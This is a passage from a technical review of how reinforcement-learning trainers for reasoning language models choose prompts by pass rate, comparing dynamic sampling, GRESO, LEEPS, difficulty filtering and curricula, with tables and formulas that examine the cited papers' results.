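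The calculation also assumes that every prompt is a fresh draw from the dataset. With 17,000 prompts and batches of 512, GRPO gets about 33 batches from one pass through the data. At 70 per cent ties, dynamic sampling gets about 10, so it needs more than three passes to make the same number of updates, and it reuses prompts the model has already trained on. In these later passes, it discards the prompts the model has learned as all-pass groups and keeps training on those the model solves only sometimes.

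If the trainer fills the batch with the first 512 mixed groups to finish, the batch will over-represent prompts with short responses. The trainer can avoid this by taking mixed groups in the order it drew their prompts.

### Comparisons with GRPO

The best-known evidence for dynamic sampling comes from *DAPO*, which added changes one at a time to plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent on AIME 2024. The first four changes raised the score to 42 per cent, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50.

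Because the changes accumulate, the eight-point gain measures the effect of adding the filter to the other four changes. On plain GRPO, the filter might have given more or less. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points is 2.4 problems on average. Each score averages 32 samples per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs. The table also doesn't give the number of responses generated to reach each score, although the filtered run needed more per step.

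Le and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using Qwen3-8B-Base and the DAPO-Math-17k dataset. Their GRPO baseline already used DAPO's clipping and token-level loss and had no KL term, so dynamic sampling was the main difference. They ran dynamic sampling once with a response budget closer to GRPO's and once with the same number of gradient steps as GRPO.

| Run | Responses generated | Gradient steps | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average of six benchmarks |
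|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 540,672 | 1,056 | 28.3% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, similar responses | 827,392 | 32 | 12.1% | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal steps | 2,859,008 | 1,056 | 27.1% | 49.6% |

The paper describes the second run as having an equal budget, but the run generated 53 per cent more responses than GRPO. It still completed only two batches, so its score of 12.1 per cent comes from very early in training. Progress was slow because the model initially solved about 2 per cent of the prompts in a batch, and the trainer had to draw about 50 prompts for each one it kept.

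When trained for the same number of steps, dynamic sampling scored about the same as GRPO but used 5.3 times as many responses. Their AIME 2024 scores, 28.3 and 27.1 per cent, differ by three correct responses out of 240. If both dynamic sampling runs began alike, the longer one used about 29 per cent of its responses in the first 3 per cent of its steps. After that, roughly a quarter of groups contained both correct and incorrect responses, so filling a batch took about four times as many responses as were kept.

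GRPO learned from the same poor starting point by updating on the few mixed groups in each batch. When 2 per cent of groups are mixed, a batch of 512 contains about ten of them, and about half of the 16 mini-batches contain none. The updates were noisy, and accuracy dropped sharply in the first 200 steps before it recovered. But the model improved, and each improvement made the next batch more likely to contain successes. Dynamic sampling sampled more than 400,000 responses for each of its first two batches, and the model couldn't improve while the trainer was filling them.

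The evaluation method exaggerates the gap between GRPO and dynamic sampling at a similar number of responses. Le and colleagues tested the larger model after every batch on five of the six benchmarks and reported the best score. That score was the best of 66 for GRPO and the best of two for the short dynamic sampling run. This can explain a few points of the gap, but probably not all 16.

On easier data, refilling needed fewer extra responses and improved results more. In the experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH described earlier, dynamic sampling scored about half a point below GRPO when both used the same number of responses. When both trained for the same number of steps, it averaged 32.9 per cent against GRPO's 31.1, but used 2.5 times as many responses.

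Studies that compare methods after a fixed number of steps therefore favor dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained each method for 200 steps and averaged scores across seven mathematics benchmarks. The complete DAPO recipe scored 34.6 per cent against 33.7 for GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, and 41.5 against 37.7 on an 8-billion-parameter model. These gains reflect the combined effect of all of DAPO's changes and the extra responses.

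*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) found no benefit from dynamic sampling, even at the same number of training steps. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with groups of eight. Dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy. With it, accuracy stopped improving after about 75 steps, while the run without it went on to reach higher accuracy. Dynamic sampling also increased the time per step by over 25 per cent. DAPO without dynamic sampling gave the best overall results.

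Lian's explanation is that the filter can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and then reward the best of the wrong ones. This can't happen in the procedure DAPO describes, which keeps or discards whole groups and never keeps one without a correct response. The modest increase in time suggests another explanation. If generation took at least half of each step, the trainer generated at most about 50 per cent more responses, so roughly two-thirds or more of the groups were already mixed. Refilling would then have removed little noise. But the result comes from one small model on one task, and the accuracy gap may be ordinary variation between runs.

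*ReNCE* (2026) keeps a group only if at least one response is correct and at least half are wrong, and refills the batch in the same way. It reports that this worked significantly better than removing only tied groups. However, *ReNCE* uses a different training objective from GRPO, and its filter also discards groups that have a gradient. The result therefore supports giving harder prompts more weight, which is a separate change from refilling.

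These experiments support dynamic sampling when the model can solve most prompts at least some of the time and generation has spare capacity. They give little reason to use it at the start of training on very hard data. A trainer could begin without the filter and add it once mixed groups are common. The *Confucius3-Math* recipe follows that order, with GRPO in the first of three stages and dynamic sampling in the other two, although Wu and colleagues don't give the extra generation needed for refilling as the reason.

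### Reusing groups and responses

A trainer that collects more mixed groups than a batch needs can keep the extras for the next batch. Wu and colleagues call this Recent Sample Recovery. In the earlier example with 70 per cent ties, four rounds produce about 614 mixed groups. Keeping the 102 that don't fit would reduce the average from four rounds per batch to 3.3, a 17 per cent reduction. The reduction is larger when the first round falls just short of a full batch. At 90 per cent mixed, one round leaves the batch 51 groups short, and nearly all of a second round is wasted unless the trainer keeps the extra mixed groups.

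The trainer updates the model before using the saved groups, so they come from a slightly older version. The standard correction is importance sampling, which reweights each response by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the older one was. Wu and colleagues found that the correction made little difference and left it out.

After the same amount of raw training data, reuse raised accuracy by up to 3 percentage points over dynamic sampling alone. Some gain is expected, since reuse gets more updates from the same data. But accuracy was also higher after the same number of updates, so the extra updates can't explain the whole gain. Wu and colleagues suggest that mixing responses from two neighboring versions of the model has a smoothing effect. They didn't test this, and the comparison appears to come from one pair of runs.

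*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) proposes AR3PO, a method that keeps past correct responses to repair failed groups, which saving surplus groups does not do. If every new response to a prompt fails, the trainer replaces one of them with an earlier correct response to the same prompt.

Reusing an earlier correct response turns an all-fail group into a mixed one without generating more samples. This suits prompts with low but nonzero pass rates, which often produce all-fail groups even after the model has found a solution. It can't help with prompts the model has never solved, because they have no correct response to reuse. The old response may also be one the current model would rarely write, and using it repeatedly could teach the model to reproduce a single solution.

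### Does filtering over-penalize wrong answers?

Gan and colleagues argue that dynamic sampling makes training on hard prompts inefficient because it strengthens the penalty on wrong responses more than the reward for correct ones. Their theorem compares the average advantage of a response before and after filtering. For a prompt with pass rate $p$, filtering multiplies the average advantage of correct responses by $\alpha^+$ and that of wrong responses by $\alpha^-$. The reciprocals of these two factors are

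$$\frac{1}{\alpha^-} = 1-(1-p)^{G-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\alpha^+} = 1-p^{G-1}$$

Given that one response is wrong, its group ties only if the other $G-1$ responses are wrong too, which has probability $(1-p)^{G-1}$, and its advantage is then zero. Its average advantage over all groups is therefore its average over mixed groups times $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$, the probability that the group is mixed. Dividing the average over all groups by this probability gives $\alpha^-$. The proof for correct responses is the same with $p$ in place of $1-p$.

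With a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, $\alpha^+$ is about 1.00 and $\alpha^-$ is 1.92. With groups of 16, $\alpha^-$ falls to 1.26. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts the model learns mainly to avoid its wrong responses and makes too little use of its rare correct ones.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Filtering doesn't change the advantage of any response it keeps. In a group with one success in eight, the correct response has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong response has −0.38, whether or not the trainer has discarded other groups. The average penalty rises only because the filter removes wrong responses whose penalty was zero.

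Filtering out all-fail groups raises the average penalty per wrong response but reduces the number of wrong responses by exactly the same factor, so the total penalty doesn't change. At a pass rate of 0.1, a group of eight has 7.2 wrong responses on average, of which 3.44 come from all-fail groups. Filtering leaves 3.76, a reduction by a factor of 7.2/3.76, or 1.92. Refilling the batch then scales the total penalty and the total reward equally, because the advantages in every mixed group still sum to zero.

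Response length or clipping could create an imbalance between correct and wrong answers. The advantages sum to zero over responses, not over tokens, so a token-level loss gives wrong answers more total weight if they are longer. Clipping can affect positive and negative advantages differently. But both effects occur in mixed groups without any filtering, so they need separate evidence.

Gan and colleagues propose a correction called Direct Advantage Amplification. When fewer than half of a group's responses are correct, it doubles the advantages of the correct ones. With one success in eight, the correct response's advantage rises to +5.29, while the advantages of the seven wrong ones still total −2.65. DAPO with this change is called DA3PO, which stands for Difficulty-aware Advantage Amplification Policy Optimization.

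The correction rebalances rewards and penalties, and it also makes the expected updates from hard groups larger. In the earlier notation, it changes a hard group's update from $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ to $\sigma(2\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$. Since $\mu_+ = \nabla p/p$, the added term points along $\nabla p$ on average, as the original update does. For a given number of successes below half, the expected update is $2-p$ times its former size, or 1.9 times at a pass rate of 0.1. Leaving aside clipping and length effects, the correction therefore gives hard prompts nearly twice their usual weight, which could help with or without dynamic sampling.

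The reported gains are large. Gan and colleagues trained two models on DAPO-Math-17k with groups of 16, and their results, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| DAPO | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| DA3PO, factor 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| DA3PO, factor 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| DA3PO, factor 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

DA3PO also raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 32 attempts, from 55.9 to 62.1 per cent on the smaller model and from 62.9 to 68.8 per cent on the larger. So the models didn't improve only by repeating solutions they already found often.

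The evaluation may inflate the scores. Gan and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method, used AIME 2024 both to monitor training and to measure the result, and chose the factor of 2 from results on the same seven benchmarks. These choices probably don't explain a gain of five points at both sizes, especially since all three factors beat DAPO, but the paper reports no repeated runs.

The experiments show that amplification helped but not why. They always combine it with dynamic sampling, so they can't show whether it repairs a fault in the filter. Adding the same factor to GRPO without filtering would help settle this. If the gain were about as large, the cause would be the extra weight on hard prompts. A run that doubled the weight of both correct and wrong responses in hard groups would also show whether favoring the correct ones matters.

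### The prompts that filtering leaves behind

The main objection to dynamic sampling is that it refills the batch but doesn't help the model with the prompts it discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which gives harder prompts more responses instead, argues that a fixed group size makes hard prompts almost certain to drop out, which biases training toward a narrow band of medium-difficulty prompts.

Ordinary GRPO learns from the same mixed groups, so the filter doesn't create that bias. A discarded prompt can also return later, when the model may be able to solve it, as *ReNCE* notes about its own filter. Refilling gives hard prompts more chances per update, because the trainer goes through the dataset faster.

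Those chances require much more sampling, however. In the equal-steps run by Le and colleagues, dynamic sampling drew enough prompts for about ten and a half passes through the dataset, compared with two for GRPO. For a prompt whose pass rate stayed at 0.1 per cent, the extra passes would raise the probability of at least one success from about 3 to 15 per cent. They would also mean more attempts on every other prompt, including those the model had no chance of solving and those it already solved every time.

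## Choosing prompts by pass rate before generating

Dynamic sampling generates every failed group before discarding it. A trainer could save that computation by predicting which prompts will produce tied groups and skipping them. Difficulty filtering makes this prediction from an estimate of each prompt's pass rate.

If the trainer generates responses to a prompt it should have skipped, it wastes one group. If it skips a prompt that would have produced a mixed group, it loses an update and may repeat the mistake, because a skipped prompt produces no new rewards to correct its estimated pass rate.

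### Filtering once, before training

The simplest filter runs before training begins. The starting model answers every prompt $n$ times, and the trainer drops prompts with no correct responses or with a pass rate above a ceiling, such as 80 per cent.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 prompts, each with a pass rate of 5 per cent. With eight responses to each, the chance that all eight fail is $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so the filter drops about 663 prompts. These prompts are usable, since each would produce a mixed group of eight about 34 per cent of the time. Over 12 passes through the data, they would produce about 2,700 mixed groups, even if their pass rates never rose.

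| Responses per prompt | Dropped at $p=0.01$ | Dropped at $p=0.05$ | Dropped at $p=0.2$ | Responses needed for 17,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 66% | 17% | 136,000 |
| 16 | 85% | 44% | 3% | 272,000 |
| 64 | 53% | 4% | under 0.1% | 1,088,000 |

A larger sample loses fewer usable prompts but can require generating more responses than training does. The total in the last row is about twice the number of responses that Le and colleagues generated in their entire GRPO run on a dataset of that size.

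The filter's pass rates also become outdated as the model trains. If training on other prompts raises a dropped prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.25, 90 per cent of its groups of eight would be mixed, but the prompt stays excluded. The prompts that were kept become too easy. At a pass rate of 0.98, every response passes in 85 per cent of groups of eight.

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external tools. For one dataset, they first removed prompts that were too easy or too hard for the model, but only about 20 per cent of the remaining prompts produced mixed groups during training. Ties were already common early in the run, so unreliable labels may have contributed as well as staleness.

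*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports no gain from filtering prompts once, based on the starting model's answers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered prompts averaged 26.3 per cent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, the same as with GRPO on unfiltered data. Filtering based on a larger model's answers gave 28.4 per cent. This two-point lead is weak evidence for using the larger model, because one problem on AIME, the smallest benchmark, changes the average by about 0.7 points.

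### Why the usual target is a pass rate of one half

Many selection methods favor prompts with a pass rate near 0.5, where the variance of a binary reward is highest. If the reward $r$ is 0 or 1, then $r^2 = r$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance $p(1-p)$ has derivative $1-2p$, so it peaks at a pass rate of $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. The same factor appears in the earlier formula for the gradient of the pass rate, $\nabla p = p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. If the contrast between correct and incorrect responses, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, is the same for every prompt, the expected update is largest for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5.

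GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the curve somewhat flatter but leaves the peak in the same place. For groups of eight, the expected updates relative to that peak are:

| Pass rate | Probability of a mixed group | Mean subtraction only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 19% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 75% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Bae and colleagues give another argument for targeting a pass rate of 0.5. They measure how much the model can learn from a prompt by the distance from the starting policy to $\pi^*$, the policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. They claim that this distance is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This bound is largest at $p = 0.5$.

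The exact distance, which follows from an equation in the same paper, is

$$D = \log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, this is 0.120, which is less than the claimed minimum of 0.125, so the bound is false as stated. It is still a good approximation when $\beta$ is large. When $\beta$ is small, the exact distance peaks at a pass rate close to $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the peak is at about 0.04. So by the paper's own measure, a small KL coefficient favors hard prompts.

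Bae and colleagues propose a filter that runs after generation. The trainer samples 16 responses to a prompt, keeps the group if its observed pass rate lies in a range such as 0.2 to 0.8, and refills the batch. This saves no generation and also discards many mixed groups. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 produces a mixed group of 16 about 56 per cent of the time, but it gets the four successes needed to pass this filter only 0.7 per cent of the time.

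Bae and colleagues report that filtering produced average gains over plain GRPO of 4.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, with less than half as many gradient updates. They also report that the filtered runs reached their best accuracy in less time. But removing only the prompts with no successes gave the smaller model an average of 24.9 per cent, slightly below plain GRPO.

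### Skipping prompts by their reward history

GRESO (GRPO with Efficient Selective Rollout) predicts ties from rewards that the trainer has already collected. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, describe a procedure that works as follows:

1. On the first pass through the data, the trainer generates a group for every prompt and records whether it tied.
2. Before each later attempt, it counts $z$, the number of tied groups in a row at the end of the prompt's record.
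3. It skips the prompt with probability $1 - p_e^{\,z}$, where $p_e$ is an exploration probability. If $p_e = 0.5$, it skips a prompt half the time after one tied group and three-quarters of the time after two. A mixed group resets $z$ to zero.
4. It discards any groups that tie anyway and draws more prompts until the batch is full.
5. After each batch, it lowers $p_e$ by 0.01 if the share of tied groups was above a target, and raises it by 0.01 otherwise.

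GRESO keeps separate exploration probabilities for prompts the model always solves and prompts it always fails. Its targets allow more all-fail groups (16.7 per cent of groups) than all-pass groups (8.3 per cent), on the intuition that hard prompts become more useful as the model improves.

The trainer also adapts the size of each refill round. It divides the number of missing groups by the share of groups that are mixed, then adds a margin of 25 per cent. If it needs 51 more groups and 75 per cent are mixed, it draws 85 prompts. A trainer with a fixed round of 512 prompts would generate about six times as many responses.

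The case for GRESO rests on the claim that prompts that tie once tend to tie again. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, more than 90 per cent of the prompts that tied in a given epoch had also tied in an earlier one. About 20 per cent of previously tied prompts later produced mixed groups. These figures are less informative than they seem, because about 80 per cent of all prompts tied late in that run. If ties had occurred at random at that rate, 20 per cent of previously tied prompts would also have produced mixed groups.

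The selection results are better evidence that ties are predictable. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of mixed groups fell to about 20 per cent under dynamic sampling but stayed above 70 per cent with GRESO.

### What GRESO saves, and when

Zheng and colleagues compared GRESO with dynamic sampling on three models and two datasets. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points in every comparison. Over 1,000 training steps, GRESO reduced total time from 178.0 to 88.3 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 52.6 to 37.9 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also report that GRESO generated up to 3.35 times fewer responses, but this figure counts only responses up to each run's best checkpoint, so it depends partly on when that checkpoint occurred.

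These results show that GRESO makes dynamic sampling cheaper. They don't show that it beats ordinary GRPO, which never refills the batch. Le and colleagues included GRESO in their comparison, with these results:

| Model and method | Responses generated | Gradient steps | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 172,032 | 672 | 31.1% |
| 1.7B, GRESO, equal responses | 173,600 | 320 | 29.6% |
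| 1.7B, GRESO, equal steps | 272,030 | 672 | 32.4% |
| 8B, GRPO | 540,672 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| 8B, GRESO, similar responses | 815,232 | 32 | 35.9% |
| 8B, GRESO, equal steps | 2,159,104 | 1,056 | 49.0% |

When both methods generated the same number of responses, GRESO scored 1.5 points below GRPO on the smaller model and made fewer than half as many updates. When both trained for the same number of steps, GRESO scored 1.3 points higher but generated 58 per cent more responses. On the larger model and harder data, it scored about a point lower than GRPO after generating four times as many responses.

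GRESO needed fewer responses than dynamic sampling only later in training. On the smaller model, both methods needed about 172,000 responses for their first 320 steps. If the longer runs began the same way, the next 352 steps took about 98,000 responses with GRESO and 250,000 with dynamic sampling. GRESO has to try a prompt before it can skip it, and the first 172,000 responses cover the MATH training set fewer than three times.

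A selector that relies on past rewards must first generate the responses that supply them, which *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls the cold-start problem. In the 8-billion-parameter run, almost every prompt had the same record of failure at first, so past rewards gave the trainer little basis for choosing between them. GRESO needed 815,232 responses for its first 32 steps, only 1.5 per cent fewer than dynamic sampling.

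A trainer can reduce this overhead by predicting difficulty from the prompt. DEPO, one of the methods surveyed in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026), trains a small text model to predict a group's advantage before generation, though it still needs a 100-step warm-up.

### Estimating the pass rate and exploring

GRESO records only whether groups tied. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's pass rate. In the standard version, all pass rates are equally likely at first, and after $k$ successes in $n$ responses the distribution is Beta$(k+1,\,n-k+1)$, with a mean of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. After eight failures, the mean is 0.10, and there is still a 7.5 per cent chance that the true pass rate is above 0.25. These figures assume that the pass rate doesn't change, so the trainer needs to give old results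 less weight as the model improves.

MoPPS, a selector of this kind, samples from the distribution of each prompt's success rate and favors prompts of intermediate predicted difficulty, as Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *LEEPS*. They found that MoPPS tried a broad range of prompts but produced fewer mixed groups early in training. Another selector, DPS, produced more mixed groups but kept returning to a narrow set of prompts.

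LEEPS is an attempt to get both a high share of mixed groups and broad coverage. At each step, the trainer draws more candidates than it needs and chooses among them:

1. It puts a prompt in the exploit pool if the prompt's latest group was mixed. Untried prompts and those whose latest group tied go in the explore pool.
2. It samples from the exploit pool with weights of $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed pass rate in the latest group.
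3. It ranks the explore pool by a score based on similar prompts and takes the highest-scoring ones.
4. It generates eight responses to each of the 256 chosen prompts and updates their records. It doesn't refill the batch.

To find similar prompts, LEEPS compares the model's internal activations at the last token of each prompt. It averages the observed pass rates of the nearest neighbors, weighted by similarity, to get an estimate $\hat{p}_{\text{near}}$. The exploration score is

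$$\frac{1-2\,|\hat{p}_{\text{near}}-0.5|}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the trainer has already selected the prompt. An untried prompt whose neighbors have a pass rate of 0.4 scores 0.8. If the model has already tried it eight times, the score falls to 0.27.

The split between the exploitation and exploration pools depends on how often each has recently produced mixed groups. If 95 per cent of exploited prompts and 45 per cent of explored prompts produce mixed groups, and a tenth of the batch goes to exploration, the mixed share of the batch is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$, which is the kind of target LEEPS uses.

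Liang and colleagues trained two mathematics models on DAPO-Math-17k and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B: responses | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: responses | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 573,000 | 37.0% | 369,000 | 45.2% |
| Dynamic sampling | 1,260,000 | 38.0% | 768,000 | 45.6% |
| MoPPS | 573,000 | 38.0% | 369,000 | 45.8% |
| DPS | 573,000 | 38.2% | 369,000 | 45.8% |
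| LEEPS | 573,000 | 39.2% | 369,000 | 47.5% |

This comparison favors selection more than the GRESO results do, because every selector used the same number of responses as GRPO and none scored lower. LEEPS also took the same total time as GRPO, at 6.8 hours for the smaller model and 12.1 for the larger. MoPPS and DPS gained about a point or less, which could be variation between runs. LEEPS's lead of a little over two points at both sizes is more convincing.

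Most of that lead depends on choosing prompts from the explore pool selectively. When Liang and colleagues chose them at random, accuracy fell to 37.5 per cent on the smaller model and 45.9 per cent on the larger.

### Testing a prompt with a small group

A trainer can also sample a few responses first and complete the group only if they look promising. Gholipour lists several methods that do this, including VIGOR, which samples a few responses to each prompt and allocates the rest of the budget according to the variance in their rewards, and Pilot-Commit, which uses a fraction of the budget for a pilot round. Liang and colleagues class SPEED-RL with methods that observe responses before filtering.

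Suppose the trainer samples four responses and generates 12 more only if the first four are mixed, meaning they include both a success and a failure. For an impossible prompt, the trainer then generates only four responses instead of 16. But at a pass rate of 0.05, the first four are mixed only 19 per cent of the time, whereas a full group of 16 would be mixed 56 per cent of the time. For such prompts, the trainer generates about 34 responses for every mixed group it completes, compared with 29 if it always samples all 16.

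Trial groups therefore save computation on prompts the model always fails or always solves, but not on prompts it rarely solves. They also shift training toward easier prompts, because they prevent two-thirds of the mixed groups that the prompt with a 5 per cent pass rate would have produced, but only an eighth of those from a prompt with a 50 per cent pass rate.

### Whether the largest update comes from the most useful prompt

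A prompt's reward variance, $p(1-p)$, indicates how large its next update is likely to be, but not how much the model will eventually gain from training on it. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 can improve by at most 0.5, while one at 0.05 can improve by up to 0.95. The harder prompt's updates also grow as the model learns, since its reward variance roughly quadruples by the time its pass rate reaches 0.25. The variance also doesn't indicate how much training on one prompt helps with others, which matters more for accuracy on new problems.

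Another test of LEEPS provides the most direct evidence for the usual target pass rate of 0.5. Sampling uniformly from the exploit pool, instead of favoring pass rates near 0.5, lowered average accuracy from 39.2 to 38.5 per cent on the smaller model and from 47.5 to 46.3 per cent on the larger. This supports giving less weight to very easy and very hard prompts. But the test didn't include weights that peak at a lower pass rate, such as 0.25, so it can't show that 0.5 is the best target.

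The benefit may also be temporary. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stored prompts of medium difficulty and reused them with newly generated responses, prioritizing pass rates near 0.5. In tests on two model families, accuracy rose faster at first but then leveled off and converged with the baseline. Baroian and Berger attribute the plateau to settings that reused prompts too aggressively.

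Some results favor harder prompts. *ReNCE* did better when it kept only groups in which at least half the responses were wrong, and Gan and colleagues raised accuracy by doubling the advantages of correct responses in hard groups. Both changed more than the choice of prompts. However, performance improved less per update on the slow-learning prompts that Chakma and colleagues studied than on easier ones, so a hard prompt's potential gain can take more updates to achieve.

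There is reasonably good evidence for avoiding prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1, but only weak evidence for preferring a pass rate of 0.5 to one of 0.25. A clearer test would be to train on each range of pass rates with the same total number of responses, and to continue until accuracy stopped rising.

### Prompts the model has never solved

At a pass rate of zero, $p(1-p)$ is zero too, but an observed rate of zero may only mean that the model has been unlucky so far. The methods differ most in how they treat these prompts:

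| Method | What happens to a prompt with no successes |
|---|---|
| One-off filter | Dropped for good |
| GRESO | Revisited at random, less often after each failed group |
| MoPPS | Revisited at random, rarely once failures accumulate |
| LEEPS | Kept in the explore pool and ranked by its neighbors' pass rates |
| Trial groups | Tested again with a few responses |
| Filter of Bae and colleagues | Kept, and tried again on each pass |
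| Prompt Replay | Left out of the replay buffer, but kept in the dataset |
| Tool-calling filter of Liu, Qian and colleagues | Kept, and tried in every epoch |

Randomly revisiting a prompt can be close to dropping it in a short run. If GRESO's exploration probability stays at 0.5, a prompt that keeps failing gets an average of only 3.5 groups of responses in 12 passes. For a prompt with a pass rate of 1 per cent and groups of eight, the chance of at least one success is 24 per cent, compared with 62 per cent if the trainer samples it on every pass. GRESO can make up some of this difference because generating fewer responses per pass leaves compute for more passes.

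LEEPS can neglect a prompt in a different way. If the model has failed on all of a prompt's neighbors, the prompt's exploration score is zero, even if the trainer has rarely tried it. The prompt stays in the pool, but the trainer chooses it only when better-ranked candidates run out. A cluster of similar hard problems could therefore go untried even as the model becomes able to solve them.

The tool-calling filter avoids this by skipping only prompts that the model solved in every attempt in the last one or two epochs. During most of training, prompts that were all-pass in one epoch had a more than 80 per cent chance of remaining so in the next for single-turn tasks, and more than 90 per cent for multi-turn tasks, so skipping them loses little. The filter retains prompts that the model fails because it may soon solve them for the first time.

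Liu, Qian and colleagues report that training reached comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn ones. Part of the gain came from a second change, updating the model on only a subset of the responses. This mattered because updates took three to five times as much computation as generation in their setting, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Where generation takes most of the computation, retrying every failed prompt in every epoch adds much more to the total.

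## Ordering prompts from easier to harder

A filter selects prompts that are useful to the model now. A curriculum also relies on the assumption that training on those prompts will make others solvable later. If it does, some prompts that used to produce all-fail groups will produce mixed groups, whereas a filter can only avoid all-fail groups.

### The transfer premise

The argument for a curriculum has four steps:

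1. The model sometimes solves the easier prompts, so their groups are mixed and give a gradient.
2. Training on them raises the model's pass rate on them.
3. The same training raises its pass rate on harder prompts, which it has so far almost always failed.
4. Once that pass rate is high enough, the harder prompts also produce mixed groups, and the model can learn from them directly.

Every step except step 3 follows from how GRPO works. Step 3, the transfer premise, can be false because a model might get better at the easier prompts while staying the same or getting worse at the harder ones.

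The earlier formula $\nabla p = p\mu_+$ shows what transfer has to achieve. Let $p_h$ be the pass rate on a hard prompt and $p_e$ the pass rate on an easy one. A small step of size $\eta$ along $\nabla p_e$ changes the hard pass rate by about $\eta\,\nabla p_h \cdot \nabla p_e$, so

$$\frac{\Delta p_h}{p_h} \approx \eta\;\mu_+^{h}\cdot\nabla p_e$$

where $\mu_+^{h}$ is the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses to the hard prompt. Training on the easy prompt therefore multiplies the hard pass rate by some factor. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the factor is above 1. If they conflict, it is below 1.

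This growth can be slow. If the pass rate on a hard prompt starts at 0.01 per cent and each step raises it by a fiftieth of its current value, it takes about 230 steps to reach 1 per cent. Until then, almost all the rewards on that prompt are zero, just as they would be with no transfer.

### How curricula choose prompts

The simplest design has fixed stages. The trainer sorts the prompts by difficulty, trains on the easiest level for a set number of steps, and then moves to the next level or adds it to the mix. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes one schedule that measures difficulty by success rate and another that measures it by the complexity of the reasoning required. It also covers curricula that change the reward instead of the prompts, such as one for coding that starts with partial credit for each test passed and later rewards only fully correct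 programs.

Fixed stages can raise the difficulty before the model is ready, or long after. Tying difficulty to the model's current performance avoids this. In *Reasoning Gym* (2025), a collection of automatically generated tasks, a word task started with three-letter words, and the length increased whenever performance exceeded 70 per cent over 20 training steps.

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses two rules for choosing training problems. The first is a curriculum that uses difficulty labels to move from easier problems to harder ones. The second is prioritized sampling, which records the success rate $s_i$ on each problem $i$ and draws that problem with probability proportional to $1-s_i$. A problem that the model always fails is therefore ten times as likely to be drawn as one it solves 90 per cent of the time.

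Prioritized sampling favors harder prompts, but only those the model sometimes solves. Kimi k1.5 subtracts the group's mean reward, so, as before, the expected update from one group is proportional to $p(1-p)$ for a fixed contrast between correct and incorrect responses. Multiplying by the sampling weight, $1-p$, gives $p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at a pass rate of one third instead of one half and is still zero at a pass rate of zero. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) also point out in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that prompts with no observed successes have zero weight in the update, however often the trainer draws them.

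The rule can therefore increase waste. If the model always fails half the prompts and solves the other half 60 per cent of the time, uniform sampling draws 50 per cent of its groups from the prompts the model always fails, and sampling in proportion to $1-s_i$ draws 71 per cent from them. The share of mixed groups of eight falls from 49 to 28 per cent. Drawing the always-failed prompts more often helps only if something else, such as transfer from the other half, is about to make them solvable.

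### A graph-search task with no successes

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) provides the clearest case of successful transfer. In its task, the model reads a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and writes out the path from the center to a given endpoint. The difficulty depends on the number of branches leaving the center and the number of nodes in each path. The hard version has ten branches and ten-node paths (10×10).

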